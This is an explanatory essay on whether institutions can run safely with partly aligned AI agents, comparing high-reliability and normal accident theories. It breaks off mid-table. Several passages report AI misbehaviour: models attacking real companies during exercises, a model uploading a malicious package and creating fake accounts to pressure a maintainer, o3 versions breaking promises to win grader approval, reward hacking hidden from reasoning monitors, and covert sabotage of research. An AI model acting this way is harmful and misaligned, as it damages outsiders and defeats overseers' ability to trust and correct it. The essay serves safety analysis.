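# Can an institution behave safely when its AI models are only partly aligned?

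## The question, and what "partly aligned" means

An institution that gives work to AI models relies on systems that usually, but not always, do what their developers intend. Whether the institution can still behave safely is an old question about organisations, now applied to AI. Organisation theorists and safety engineers have argued for decades over how far rules, reviews, separated duties and backups can make up for unreliable parts, and AI researchers have recently joined them.

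The hopeful answer is that institutions might manage partly aligned AI models as they already manage fallible people. Banks employ clerks who make mistakes and a few who steal, so they require two signatures, use auditors, and separate the person who approves a payment from the person who makes it. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, gives the example of science, which turns the work of fallible people into reliable knowledge through organised cooperation, criticism and correction.

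The question is practical now because companies already use imperfect models. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that firms already use groups of models in research tools, software engineering, data analytics and customer service. Developers also cannot reliably tell before release how a model will behave. After its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, the AI developer Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

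The comparison with human staff is imperfect. An operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent at will, so reputation and the fear of dismissal may have little influence on its behavior. Agents that look like separate colleagues may also run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Törnberg therefore treats theories of human institutions as only a starting point, to be tested by experiment.

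### The terms

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have given it. A *partly aligned model* acts as its developer intends in most situations but sometimes doesn't, because it makes an error, has learned a bias, or is pursuing another goal.

An *institution* is a standing arrangement of roles, rules, information flows and checks that turns the acts of its members, human or AI, into collective outcomes. The question is worth asking because the same members can produce different outcomes under different arrangements. A *safe outcome* is one without serious harm to the people the institution serves or to outsiders. Nobody can promise that every outcome will be safe, so an institution counts as safe if serious harm from its acts stays acceptably rare over years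 of operation.

An *AI agent* is a language model with a role and, usually, tools, so that it can carry out a task with many steps without a person directing each one. Shen and colleagues use the term *AI organisation* for a group of agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. An AI organisation can be a whole institution or part of one that also includes people.

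*Redundancy* means having more than one component, check or person that can do the same job, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. An *AI control protocol* is a standing arrangement of monitoring, restriction and review meant to keep outcomes acceptable even if a model is misaligned. Developers already describe such protocols as part of their safety work. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists AI control among its mitigations, along with training and safeguards on the model's use.

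### A firm staffed mostly by agents

Suppose a software firm with twelve human employees sells appointment and prescription software to clinics, and AI agents do nearly all of the daily work. A manager agent splits each product request into tickets, and coding agents write the changes. Other coding agents review the changes and approve them or send them back with comments. A release agent runs the tests and ships the result to the clinics. Shen and colleagues built a team much like this for their experiments, with project managers, coders, a ticketing system and peer approval. This example adds the release agent and the human staff.

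The people at the firm set priorities, approve every change that affects prescriptions or patient records, read a sample of the rest, and can withdraw a release. The agents all run on the same model. On a normal day the firm ships 200 changes. The three outcomes it has most reason to fear are a clinic seeing a wrong dose, patient records leaking, and an agent doing damage on someone else's computers.

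### Three kinds of partial alignment

How much the firm's checks are worth depends on why its model goes wrong.

**Scattered errors** are mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, so the same agent would probably get the same ticket right on another try. Suppose one change in a hundred contains a dangerous defect and a reviewer misses one such defect in ten. With a single reviewer, one change in 1,000 reaches the clinics with a dangerous defect, or one every five days at 200 changes a day. A second reviewer with the same miss rate, whose misses are independent of the first's, reduces this to one in 10,000, or one every fifty days. Redundancy works very well against scattered errors, and the firm can add as many independent reviewers as it needs.

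**Shared biases** are errors that every copy of the model tends to make. Suppose the model has learned to treat a certain way of rounding doses as harmless. The coding agent rounds that way, and both reviewers approve it for the same reason. For such defects, the second reviewer adds work but no protection. But a shared bias is stable, so a pharmacist who notices the rounding once can have it corrected everywhere.

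**Purposeful pursuit of another goal** means that an agent acts to achieve something other than what the firm wants. The goal need not be sinister. For example, the agent might care about getting its tickets approved, while the firm cares about working software. Such an agent can take the checks into account when it acts, so defects no longer arrive at random and the reviewer's miss rate is no longer fixed at one in ten. This makes calculations like the one above unreliable. The firm needs checks that would hold up against an opponent, and it has to ask whether the reviewing agents might share the goal of the agent under review.

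Researchers at Anthropic, writing on the company's Alignment Science Blog, similarly distinguish between a model that fails to notice a harm and one that notices it and goes ahead, which call for different safeguards. When judging misconduct in tests, they tell the two apart by examining what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed when they altered the situation. An institution usually has to choose its safeguards without such an inquiry.

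### Which kinds the evidence shows

The best measurements of scattered error come from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 (the model always fails in the same way) to 1 (every failure is different).

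Across science questions, general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, this share rose the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. It was higher even in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, though accuracy hardly differed between them. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more scattered on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

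That is fairly good news for the clinic-software firm, because redundancy reduces scatter. When the team averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. The remedy is limited in practice because the firm cannot average repeated releases of a change to the clinics the way it can average 32 answers to a question.

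The result also has limits. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so even when it is high, the bias can still be large enough to hurt someone. The frontier models tested date from 2025. The tasks all had a clear right answer, and the researchers thought the training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that bias would dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. The decomposition also does not separate the two other kinds of partial alignment, since a shared blind spot and a steadily pursued goal both count as bias.

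The most detailed evidence on shared bias is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all attacked the same real company. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. If the firm's coder and three reviewers had been those four runs, their agreement would have been very weak evidence that they were right.

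In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also describes the model as reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In a later replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, too often for the original incident to have been a slip. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the replication really was a simulation, and the newer models said so before they acted.

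Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the history that led up to them, and the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. But when an automated monitor read the model's own reasoning, it accepted the model's conclusion that nothing real was at stake. Some of the bias therefore came from the task and the story the model had built around it, rather than from the model itself. A reviewer who sees the evidence without that story may avoid the bias, even if the reviewer is another copy of the model.

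It is unclear whether any of this was purposeful. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. But making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what it did until the evidence became unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it described them as misalignment. In a separate incident at AISI, also in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. That pressure is hard to explain as an error, though no real-world harm followed.

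The clearest measurement of something like a separate goal comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having a grader, usually an automated one, score its outputs. The model can end up with the goal of doing the task well or the goal of getting the grader's approval, and these goals look identical as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

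| Stage of OpenAI's o3 in training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These were intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so the percentages do not describe a product anyone uses, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The trend is still worth taking seriously because Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor in deployment as a grader. At the clinic-software firm, the grader is whoever reviews the code. A reward-seeking agent would give the reviewer what looks correct, and nobody knows what it would do when no one reviews its work. The 9% in the table shows that such a model behaves well when it believes good behaviour will be rewarded, and human institutions have long experience with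 people who do the same.

Google's report also gives a reason why partial alignment may be hard to detect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (Cheng, 2026), quotes the report's account of a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (shortcuts that earn a score without doing the task) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while hacking-related vocabulary in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This could have happened without any intention to hide, because training discouraged the model from talking about shortcuts but didn't stop it from taking them. An overseer who relied on reading the model's reasoning would have seen an improvement.

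Outright sabotage of an employer's aims is rarer in the record, but it has been documented. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. The researchers lead with the clearest transcripts they found, so the examples are better evidence that sabotage happens than of how often it does. A firm planning for 2027 would be unwise to assume it will meet only one of the three kinds.

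### The positions, and where they part

According to high-reliability theory, some organisations run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents through redundancy, training, culture and flexible authority. According to sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and leave no slack between steps will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them. Systems safety engineers argue that safety depends on the design of the whole system, so reliable parts can still form a dangerous one. In the recent debate about AI, one side argues that well-designed institutions can turn imperfect agents into reliable and accountable collectives, a view close to Törnberg's. The other side, which includes Shen and colleagues, argues that alignment "does not compose by default", so even a group of well-aligned models may behave worse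 than one of them alone.

Their disagreements come down to a handful of points that evidence can bear on:

- whether institutions act on warnings, or let them pass, a question that OpenAI's agents raised in July 2026 when about 700 of them joined an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face;
- whether backups fail independently or together, above all when the backup is another copy of the same model;
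- whether an institution can withstand members who work against it;
- whether people can keep institutions made of fast, numerous agents simple and slow enough to correct.

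## High-reliability theory: how some organisations keep hazardous work safe

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that a few organisations with very dangerous technology were having far fewer accidents than expected. They went inside these organisations to interview staff and watch ordinary days, whereas most research on such technology started from a disaster and worked backwards. The group started with the US air traffic control system, the power operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two Navy aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. Later they added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon.

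The group used the term "high-reliability organisation" narrowly. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, explains that it meant an organisation from which society demands failure-free operation, because one serious error could end the whole industry. Doing dangerous work was not enough for an organisation to qualify, and the group never counted NASA as one.

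The carriers were the hardest case to explain. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed the two ships under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart and tend to stay in their jobs, but the carriers had neither advantage. Half the officers left every year, almost the entire crew changed about every forty months, and no one on or off the ship knew every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. La Porte and Paula Consolini summed up the puzzle in the title of a 1991 article, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*.

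### How a carrier deck stays safe

A jet landing on a carrier has to catch a cable with its tail hook, and an engine below deck brakes the cable. Before every landing, the crew must set each of the four engines for the weight and speed of the approaching aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear the hook out, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. On a busy day the crew makes between 600 and 1,000 settings.

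Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, so one confused team can get only one setting wrong. People in two other places repeat the settings over the ship's communication net, and as many as a dozen others may be listening. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners wait for departures from the expected routine rather than following every word, and react to them almost at once. A mistake from the control tower could still affect all four engines, so the Navy put further independent checks there.

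Aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the *Enterprise* by April 1987. The landings required about a million settings, and there was no record of an aircraft being lost because of a wrong one. Experienced chiefs estimated that there had been six or seven serious setting errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. The researchers used this to estimate the rate of harmful errors at about one in a million.

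It is harder to say how much of this the checks achieved, because the Navy did not record errors that someone caught in time. Suppose that the teams got one setting in a thousand wrong. The checks would then have to stop 999 of every thousand errors. Three checks could do that even if each missed one error in ten, as long as their misses were independent:

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

Watching for problems only helps if the person who sees one can act on it. A carrier's formal hierarchy is steep, but events on deck move too fast for an appeal up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations on seeing danger. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. Because a missed danger can kill people and a false alarm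 only causes some delay, the Navy does not want sailors to wait until they are certain.

La Porte and Consolini described the same crew as bureaucratic in quiet periods and much less hierarchical when the pace of work rises. Officers from many units argue out the plan for the next day's flying. Each resists demands that would endanger their own unit, and a superior gives an order only when the officers cannot agree.

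The tolerance for false alarms extends to people who report their own mistakes. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of a 1999 paper by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, mentions a sailor who received a commendation for reporting that he had lost a tool, even though the report grounded all the aircraft. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, and the person who lost it may be the only one who knows it is missing. Punishing sailors for losing tools would probably prevent few losses and discourage sailors from reporting them.

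All of this depends on training. At any moment nearly everyone aboard is both teaching and learning. A typical lieutenant commander does one job, trains juniors and prepares for the next post, while long-serving chief petty officers move between similar ships and bring unwritten know-how with them. Because many people can do several jobs, the ship has backups without a second crew. Rochlin and colleagues credit the high turnover with part of the safety record. Newcomers question the routines and old chiefs defend them, so people keep re-examining details that a more settled crew might stop noticing.

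The Navy cut one carrier's pre-deployment training by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew managed, but the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This evidence rests on observers' judgement of one ship, but it is the closest the study came to testing the effect of removing a safeguard.

### The five traits

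The early Berkeley papers mostly described the conditions under which reliable organisations work. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld wanted to know what people in them do, moment to moment, that stops small errors from growing into disasters. They listed five habits, which together they called mindfulness.

*Preoccupation with failure* means treating every lapse and near miss as information about the health of the whole system. It also means treating a long run of success as a hazard, because success makes people inattentive. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they give the organisation more to learn from. But this depends on people reporting them, which makes the number of reports hard to interpret. The Field Guide cites a 1996 study in which Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing units reported more errors because they were more open about them.

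People have to ignore most of what they see to get any work done, and *reluctance to simplify* is meant to keep them from ignoring the wrong thing. The Finnish transport agency Traficom's summary of Weick and Sutcliffe's later work lists varied checks, adversarial reviews and people with different perspectives as remedies. Different perspectives make it less likely that everyone will accept the same mistaken diagnosis. At Diablo Canyon, staff remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail. The Claude models that decided a real company must be part of their exercise made the kind of error this habit is meant to catch.

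*Sensitivity to operations* means that people at every level keep an up-to-date picture of the work, so that they notice deviations sooner. The listeners on the carrier's net are an example. In a hospital it often means organising the system around the person at the bedside.

*Commitment to resilience* means expecting some errors to get through despite precautions, and preparing to limit the harm they cause. People practise improvising with incomplete information. When a problem arises, those with relevant knowledge form an informal group to deal with it, then disband when it is over.

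The fifth habit is *deference to expertise*, which was called *underspecification of structures* in 1999 before Weick and Sutcliffe renamed it. Whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, regardless of rank, like the sailor who halts flight operations. This saves the time needed to send information up the hierarchy and an order back down, and less detail gets lost on the way.

Weick and his co-authors also challenged Perrow's normal accident theory, arguing that unforeseen interactions and a lack of slack depend partly on the people running a system, not only on its technology. People who understand a system better find fewer of its interactions surprising, and people who can interrupt a process create slack that the designers did not provide. If they are right, good organisation can weaken the conditions that Perrow blames for accidents.

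### Limits the theorists admit, and one they chose

The Berkeley researchers begin their 1987 paper by accepting that the case for "normal" accidents looks well grounded in both experience and theory, and they present the carriers as members of a small group of exceptions. These exceptions are expensive because they need duplicate equipment, people with time to spare and many weeks at sea that produce nothing except training. Managers looking for efficiency tend to cut these things.

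The Navy also had weaknesses. Rochlin and colleagues called it a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to admit it wasn't ready until the situation was dangerous. The *Enterprise*, which had a spotless arresting-gear record, had recently run aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because it was taking part in an exercise that combined two usually separate ones. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book to which Roberts contributed, adds that the units in the original research were parts of larger organisations and did not necessarily represent the whole. Rochlin thought "reliability-seeking" would have been a more accurate label than "high reliability", which suggests that the researchers had measured these organisations against some absolute standard.

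A more serious problem is that the researchers picked organisations they already believed to be successful. Bourrier says that they did this deliberately and never meant to test which organisations in a large sample qualified. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, likewise describe a project centred on organisations already achieving high reliability. Suppose that 100 organisations each have a 10% chance of a disaster in any decade. After twenty years, about 81 of them will have a clean record through luck alone. Someone who studied only those 81 could list their habits without discovering that the other 19 had the same ones. Perrow also accused the researchers of losing their objectivity by getting too close to the people they were studying.

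This objection does not much weaken the evidence from the arresting-gear record. If the million settings were independent, the lack of any losses makes it unlikely that the true loss rate is above about three in a million. But the crew repeats this task hundreds of times a day, with a known right answer each time. No organisation can build up a comparable record for a catastrophe that might happen once in fifty years.

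In the theorists' defence, they wanted to know how such performance was possible at all, and for that question successful cases are the right ones to study. They also had no intention of giving recommendations. Anyone who wants to copy the model, however, needs to know which habits actually cause the safety. (There are other critics. The political scientist Scott Sagan set the theory against Perrow's in 1993 as the optimistic side of a dispute, and Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) question whether reliability is the right target in the first place.)

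### What happened when hospitals copied the model

Hospitals are a better test because nobody picked them for already being safe. In *High-Reliability Health Care*, Chassin and Loeb (2013) wrote that no hospital had achieved consistent excellence throughout, and proposed a framework for getting closer to the standard of aviation and nuclear power. Both worked at the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The five traits are useful partly because, as *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out, an observer could assess an organisation on them before anything has gone seriously wrong.

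*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of high-reliability practices in healthcare. Only eleven of the 3,305 records found in the search met the review's criteria, and four of those eleven bear directly on serious harm. Three of the four, by teams led by Lyren, Sculli and Sawyer, studied hospitals that introduced high-reliability programmes. The fourth, *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021), examined whether hospitals with more developed practices had less harm.

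| Study | Design | Other findings | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyren and colleagues, 2017 | 32 children's hospitals, before and after, 2012–2015 | Eight of nine hospital-acquired conditions fell, by 9% to 71% | Fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 events per 10,000 patient days |
| Sculli and colleagues, 2022 | One veterans' hospital, before and after, 2016–2018 | Reports of non-serious events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients; potentially serious events fell from 104 to 42 | No significant change |
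| Sawyer and colleagues, 2025 | 18 veterans' facilities with the programme, compared with 121 others | Larger gains in teamwork and openness about errors; more reporting | No significant difference |
| Randall and colleagues, 2021 | 25 children's hospitals, compared over one year | Scores varied little between hospitals | No link with the overall score; less harm where safety culture scored higher |

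The children's hospitals in the top row have the most impressive result, but they had no comparison group. Their network also required them to adopt "care bundles", fixed sets of good practices for preventing a particular infection or injury. A bundle for inserting catheters properly might reduce infections even in a hospital with a poor safety culture, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from high-reliability principles.

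Sawyer's team had the best design of the four because it compared facilities with and without the programme over the same period. Staff in the programme became more open about errors and reported more of them. Recorded adverse events, meaning those that caused harm short of death or permanent injury, rose slightly in facilities with the programme and fell in the others. Morales and colleagues think this was probably because of better detection and reporting. That is plausible given what Edmondson found in nursing units, but it also means a hospital can't tell from these counts whether it has become safer. Deaths and permanent injuries are harder to overlook, and they did not differ significantly between the two groups, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a real benefit.

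Randall and colleagues found that each extra point a hospital scored for safety culture was associated with 37% lower odds of being in a worse quartile for harm. For the overall high-reliability score, the odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.05, which is compatible with no effect. The hospitals scored themselves, and the analysis included only 25 of the 95 invited. Only one of the team's four tests was positive, so the safety-culture result could be due to chance.

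Morales and colleagues conclude that high-reliability practices improve patient safety. This seems to overstate the benefit for serious harm, especially as they did not grade the quality of the studies. There is decent evidence that these programmes get people to speak up more, but much weaker evidence that they prevent deaths. One possible reason is that a hospital can adopt the vocabulary and training courses within a year or two, whereas the Navy had decades of practice and chiefs who had spent their careers on carriers.

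### What the theory assumes about the members

The deck routines also depend on the crew's willingness to cooperate. Officers of the same rank compete for good ratings, but each gains when the unit does well, and Rochlin and colleagues rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague. Letting the most junior sailor stop operations is sensible when practically nobody would abuse that power. A member with a different goal could exploit the same trust, and the carrier study offers little guidance on how to guard against such a person.

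In this theory, safety also depends on long experience, and much of what the chiefs know is not in any manual. An AI agent at the clinic-software firm has its training, its instructions and whatever files it can open. It might know the coding rules better than any employee and still not know that one clinic depends on an undocumented workaround. Once somebody writes a lesson down, though, the firm can give it to every agent the same day, whereas the Navy has to move people between ships to spread what they have learned.

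Willingness to speak up may be the most fragile of these assumptions. Google's small training run left a model quieter about its shortcuts, which is like discouraging sailors from reporting lost tools. But if an agent mainly wants approval, as the later versions of o3 seemed to, rewarding reports may lead it to report whatever earns approval. Sailors may want approval too, but they also work a few metres from the aircraft, so their own safety gives them a reason to be honest.

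The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied the theory to AI in a 2018 note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. Every AI system is deployed by a human organisation, he argued, so in high-risk uses the people and the AI together have to function as a high-reliability organisation. Even a very accurate model is not enough if the staff around it ignore near misses. Dietterich wanted AI systems to help by watching their own behaviour, the human team and their surroundings for anomalies. If an organisation could not become highly reliable, he thought it should not deploy the AI.

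The hospital results suggest that few organisations would meet this demanding standard just by adopting a programme. Dietterich was also writing when AI was usually a tool used by a human team. At the clinic-software firm, agents make up most of the team, so they would have to notice near misses, question convenient explanations and halt a release that looked wrong. The firm could get some idea of whether they do by planting known defects in test releases and counting how often an agent halts one unprompted.

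## Normal accident theory: why some systems will fail however well they are run

Charles Perrow thought that some technologies would have serious accidents even if the people running them had every habit the Berkeley researchers admired. He called these accidents "normal", meaning inevitable rather than common. He came to this view while writing a paper for the President's Commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. He argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that better training or equipment could not have prevented the accident, and he extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft and ships in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

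### The argument

The first premise is that nothing people build or run is perfect. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow (2001) lists the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings as possible sources of failure. Good management makes these failures rarer but cannot eliminate them, so engineers add backups, buffers and alarms, which usually contain the damage.

Occasionally, though, two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer foresaw. Together they can get past safeguards that would have stopped each one separately, and they confuse the operators, whose training did not cover the combination. Unless the system has enough slack for people to stop and work out what is happening, the failure spreads before they understand it. Perrow concludes that when a system allows such combinations and has no slack, the accident comes from the system itself, and trying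 harder will not rule it out, though it may be very rare.

Some arithmetic shows why designers cannot foresee every combination. A plant with 1,000 parts that can fail has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 41 billion possible sets of four. Suppose that a billion of these combinations are dangerous and that each has one chance in a billion of happening during the plant's life. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

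1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Any particular accident is then extremely unlikely, but an accident of some kind is more likely than not. This conclusion depends heavily on the invented numbers. With a million dangerous combinations instead of a billion, the chance of any accident falls to 0.1%. Perrow's premises show that such accidents are possible, but not how soon to expect one.

### Complexity and coupling

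*Interactive complexity* is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. It is higher when parts sit close together, one component serves several others, there are many feedback loops, and operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. Many chemical plants use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can upset a stage that seems unrelated to it. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown affects the next steps in an obvious way. Advanced technology is not always complex in this sense. Perrow considers the jet engine more linear than the piston engine it replaced.

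*Tight coupling* is a lack of slack between steps. The steps cannot wait, they have to happen in a fixed order, and the only backups are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, reorder or improvise. A university, for example, can find a substitute for an absent teacher and reverse a bad decision next term.

Perrow put the two dimensions together in a chart, from which these examples come:

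| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, continuous production of drugs or bread | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research and development firms, welfare agencies |

The theory applies to the top right cell. A dam can also fail disastrously, but engineers can understand how, because one component fails and causes others to fail. Perrow calls this a component failure accident. Such accidents are far more common than system accidents, and he agrees that better management could prevent them.

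Some systems have moved out of the dangerous cell. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in narrow, well-separated lanes. The clinic-software firm could loosen its coupling in a similar way by holding each release for a day. If a system can kill hundreds of people at once and nobody can make it simpler or slower, Perrow recommends scaling it back sharply or abandoning it.

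### Three Mile Island

The accident began early on 28 March 1979, in the part of the plant that carries heat away from the reactor. A faulty valve let water into the equipment that purifies the cooling water, which probably stopped the flow. Backup pumps should have taken over, but someone had left two valves closed after a routine test. A tag hanging from a switch covered the control room light that would have revealed this (Downer, 2010, *Anatomy of a Disaster*). The plant's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in some other designs.

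Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve stuck open, and the reactor's coolant began to escape. The valve had failed once before, so the plant had installed an indicator. But the indicator only showed whether a signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had moved, so the valve appeared closed in the control room. The operators could also have checked the readings from the drain pipe below the valve, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so those readings were no longer reliable.

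According to *Accidents, Normal*, the operators would have handled any one of these four failures easily. All except the failure of the new indicator had happened before.

An emergency system started pumping water into the reactor, as it should have. By then water in the core was turning to steam, and the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, went up instead of down. No gauge measured the water in the core directly, so the operators thought the reactor had plenty of water when it was running short. They had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because that can damage the plant. They therefore cut the emergency flow by about half, and over half of the core melted.

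Perrow gives several reasons why the operators did not realise their mistake. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. They read one temperature as 230 degrees when the printout later showed 285, perhaps because the lower number fitted the explanation they already believed. Their training had covered only accidents with one main cause, since nobody can rehearse every combination of causes. A supervisor later testified that the crew knew they were experiencing something different, but based each decision on something they knew about.

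About two hours into the accident, a new arrival worked out what was wrong. The crew closed a second valve behind the stuck one, which stopped the loss of water, according to a National Academies account.

After the accident, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, told operators at similar plants to keep the emergency water running. A few months later, following this instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the guidance moved back toward the old version. This is good evidence for Perrow's view, because the right action depended on the kind of accident, and operators had to act before they could know which kind they were in.

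### Who should be in charge?

Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems also place contradictory demands on the organisations that run them. A failure that spreads quickly calls for central command, because the response has to be immediate and coordinated, and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when small failures combine unexpectedly, the people closest to the equipment have the best chance of understanding them, and they need the freedom to depart from the plan. Perrow doubted that any organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time, and found that risky ones usually leaned towards central control. The only solution he saw was to redesign the technology and accept some loss of efficiency.

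The high-reliability theorists reply that authority can move, as it did on the carriers when the pace of work rose. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes a second version of the reply, in which leaders set the premises for decisions centrally and people on the spot make the decisions. Much of the coordination then happens in advance, through training and shared rules.

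This answer works well for a carrier deck, where the sailor who halts a landing can usually see the danger, but it is less convincing for Three Mile Island. The operators there already had the authority to act on their own judgement, and they used it to reduce the water that the core needed. They were also following a centrally taught rule that the pressuriser must not fill, which was wrong that morning. Moving authority to the people nearest the problem only helps if they understand the problem, or at least realise that they don't.

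### Sagan and the false warnings of nuclear attack

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This case should have favored high-reliability theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war. Sagan nevertheless judged that Perrow's theory explained the history better.

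Sagan also gave more weight to the organisation itself. People in a large organisation can only attend to a few problems at once, so chance partly determines which solution is applied to which problem. Its units also have their own interests, such as budgets and reputations, that compete with safety. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan found that these interests made training ineffective, often kept people from learning from accidents, and could lead them to draw lessons that made things worse. Secrecy and blame serve the same interests, because a unit that hides a failure or blames one person for it does not have to change.

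The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 illustrate Sagan's point. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, collected data from satellites and radars and sent its warnings to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. On 9 November 1979, screens at all three showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

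Press reports based on Pentagon briefings blamed a staff member who had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, describes this as a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be replicated. The *New York Times* heard from its sources that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. Yet Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reportedly received a call at three in the morning about 2,200 missiles, and was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned that it was a false alarm. (The Archive dates the call to this incident, but Kimball (2019) dates it to the following June.)

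The June 1980 alarms had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff could not see what the other posts were seeing.

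*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction on the website russianforces.org, gives the sequence for 3 June:

| Time after first alarm | What happened |
|---|---|
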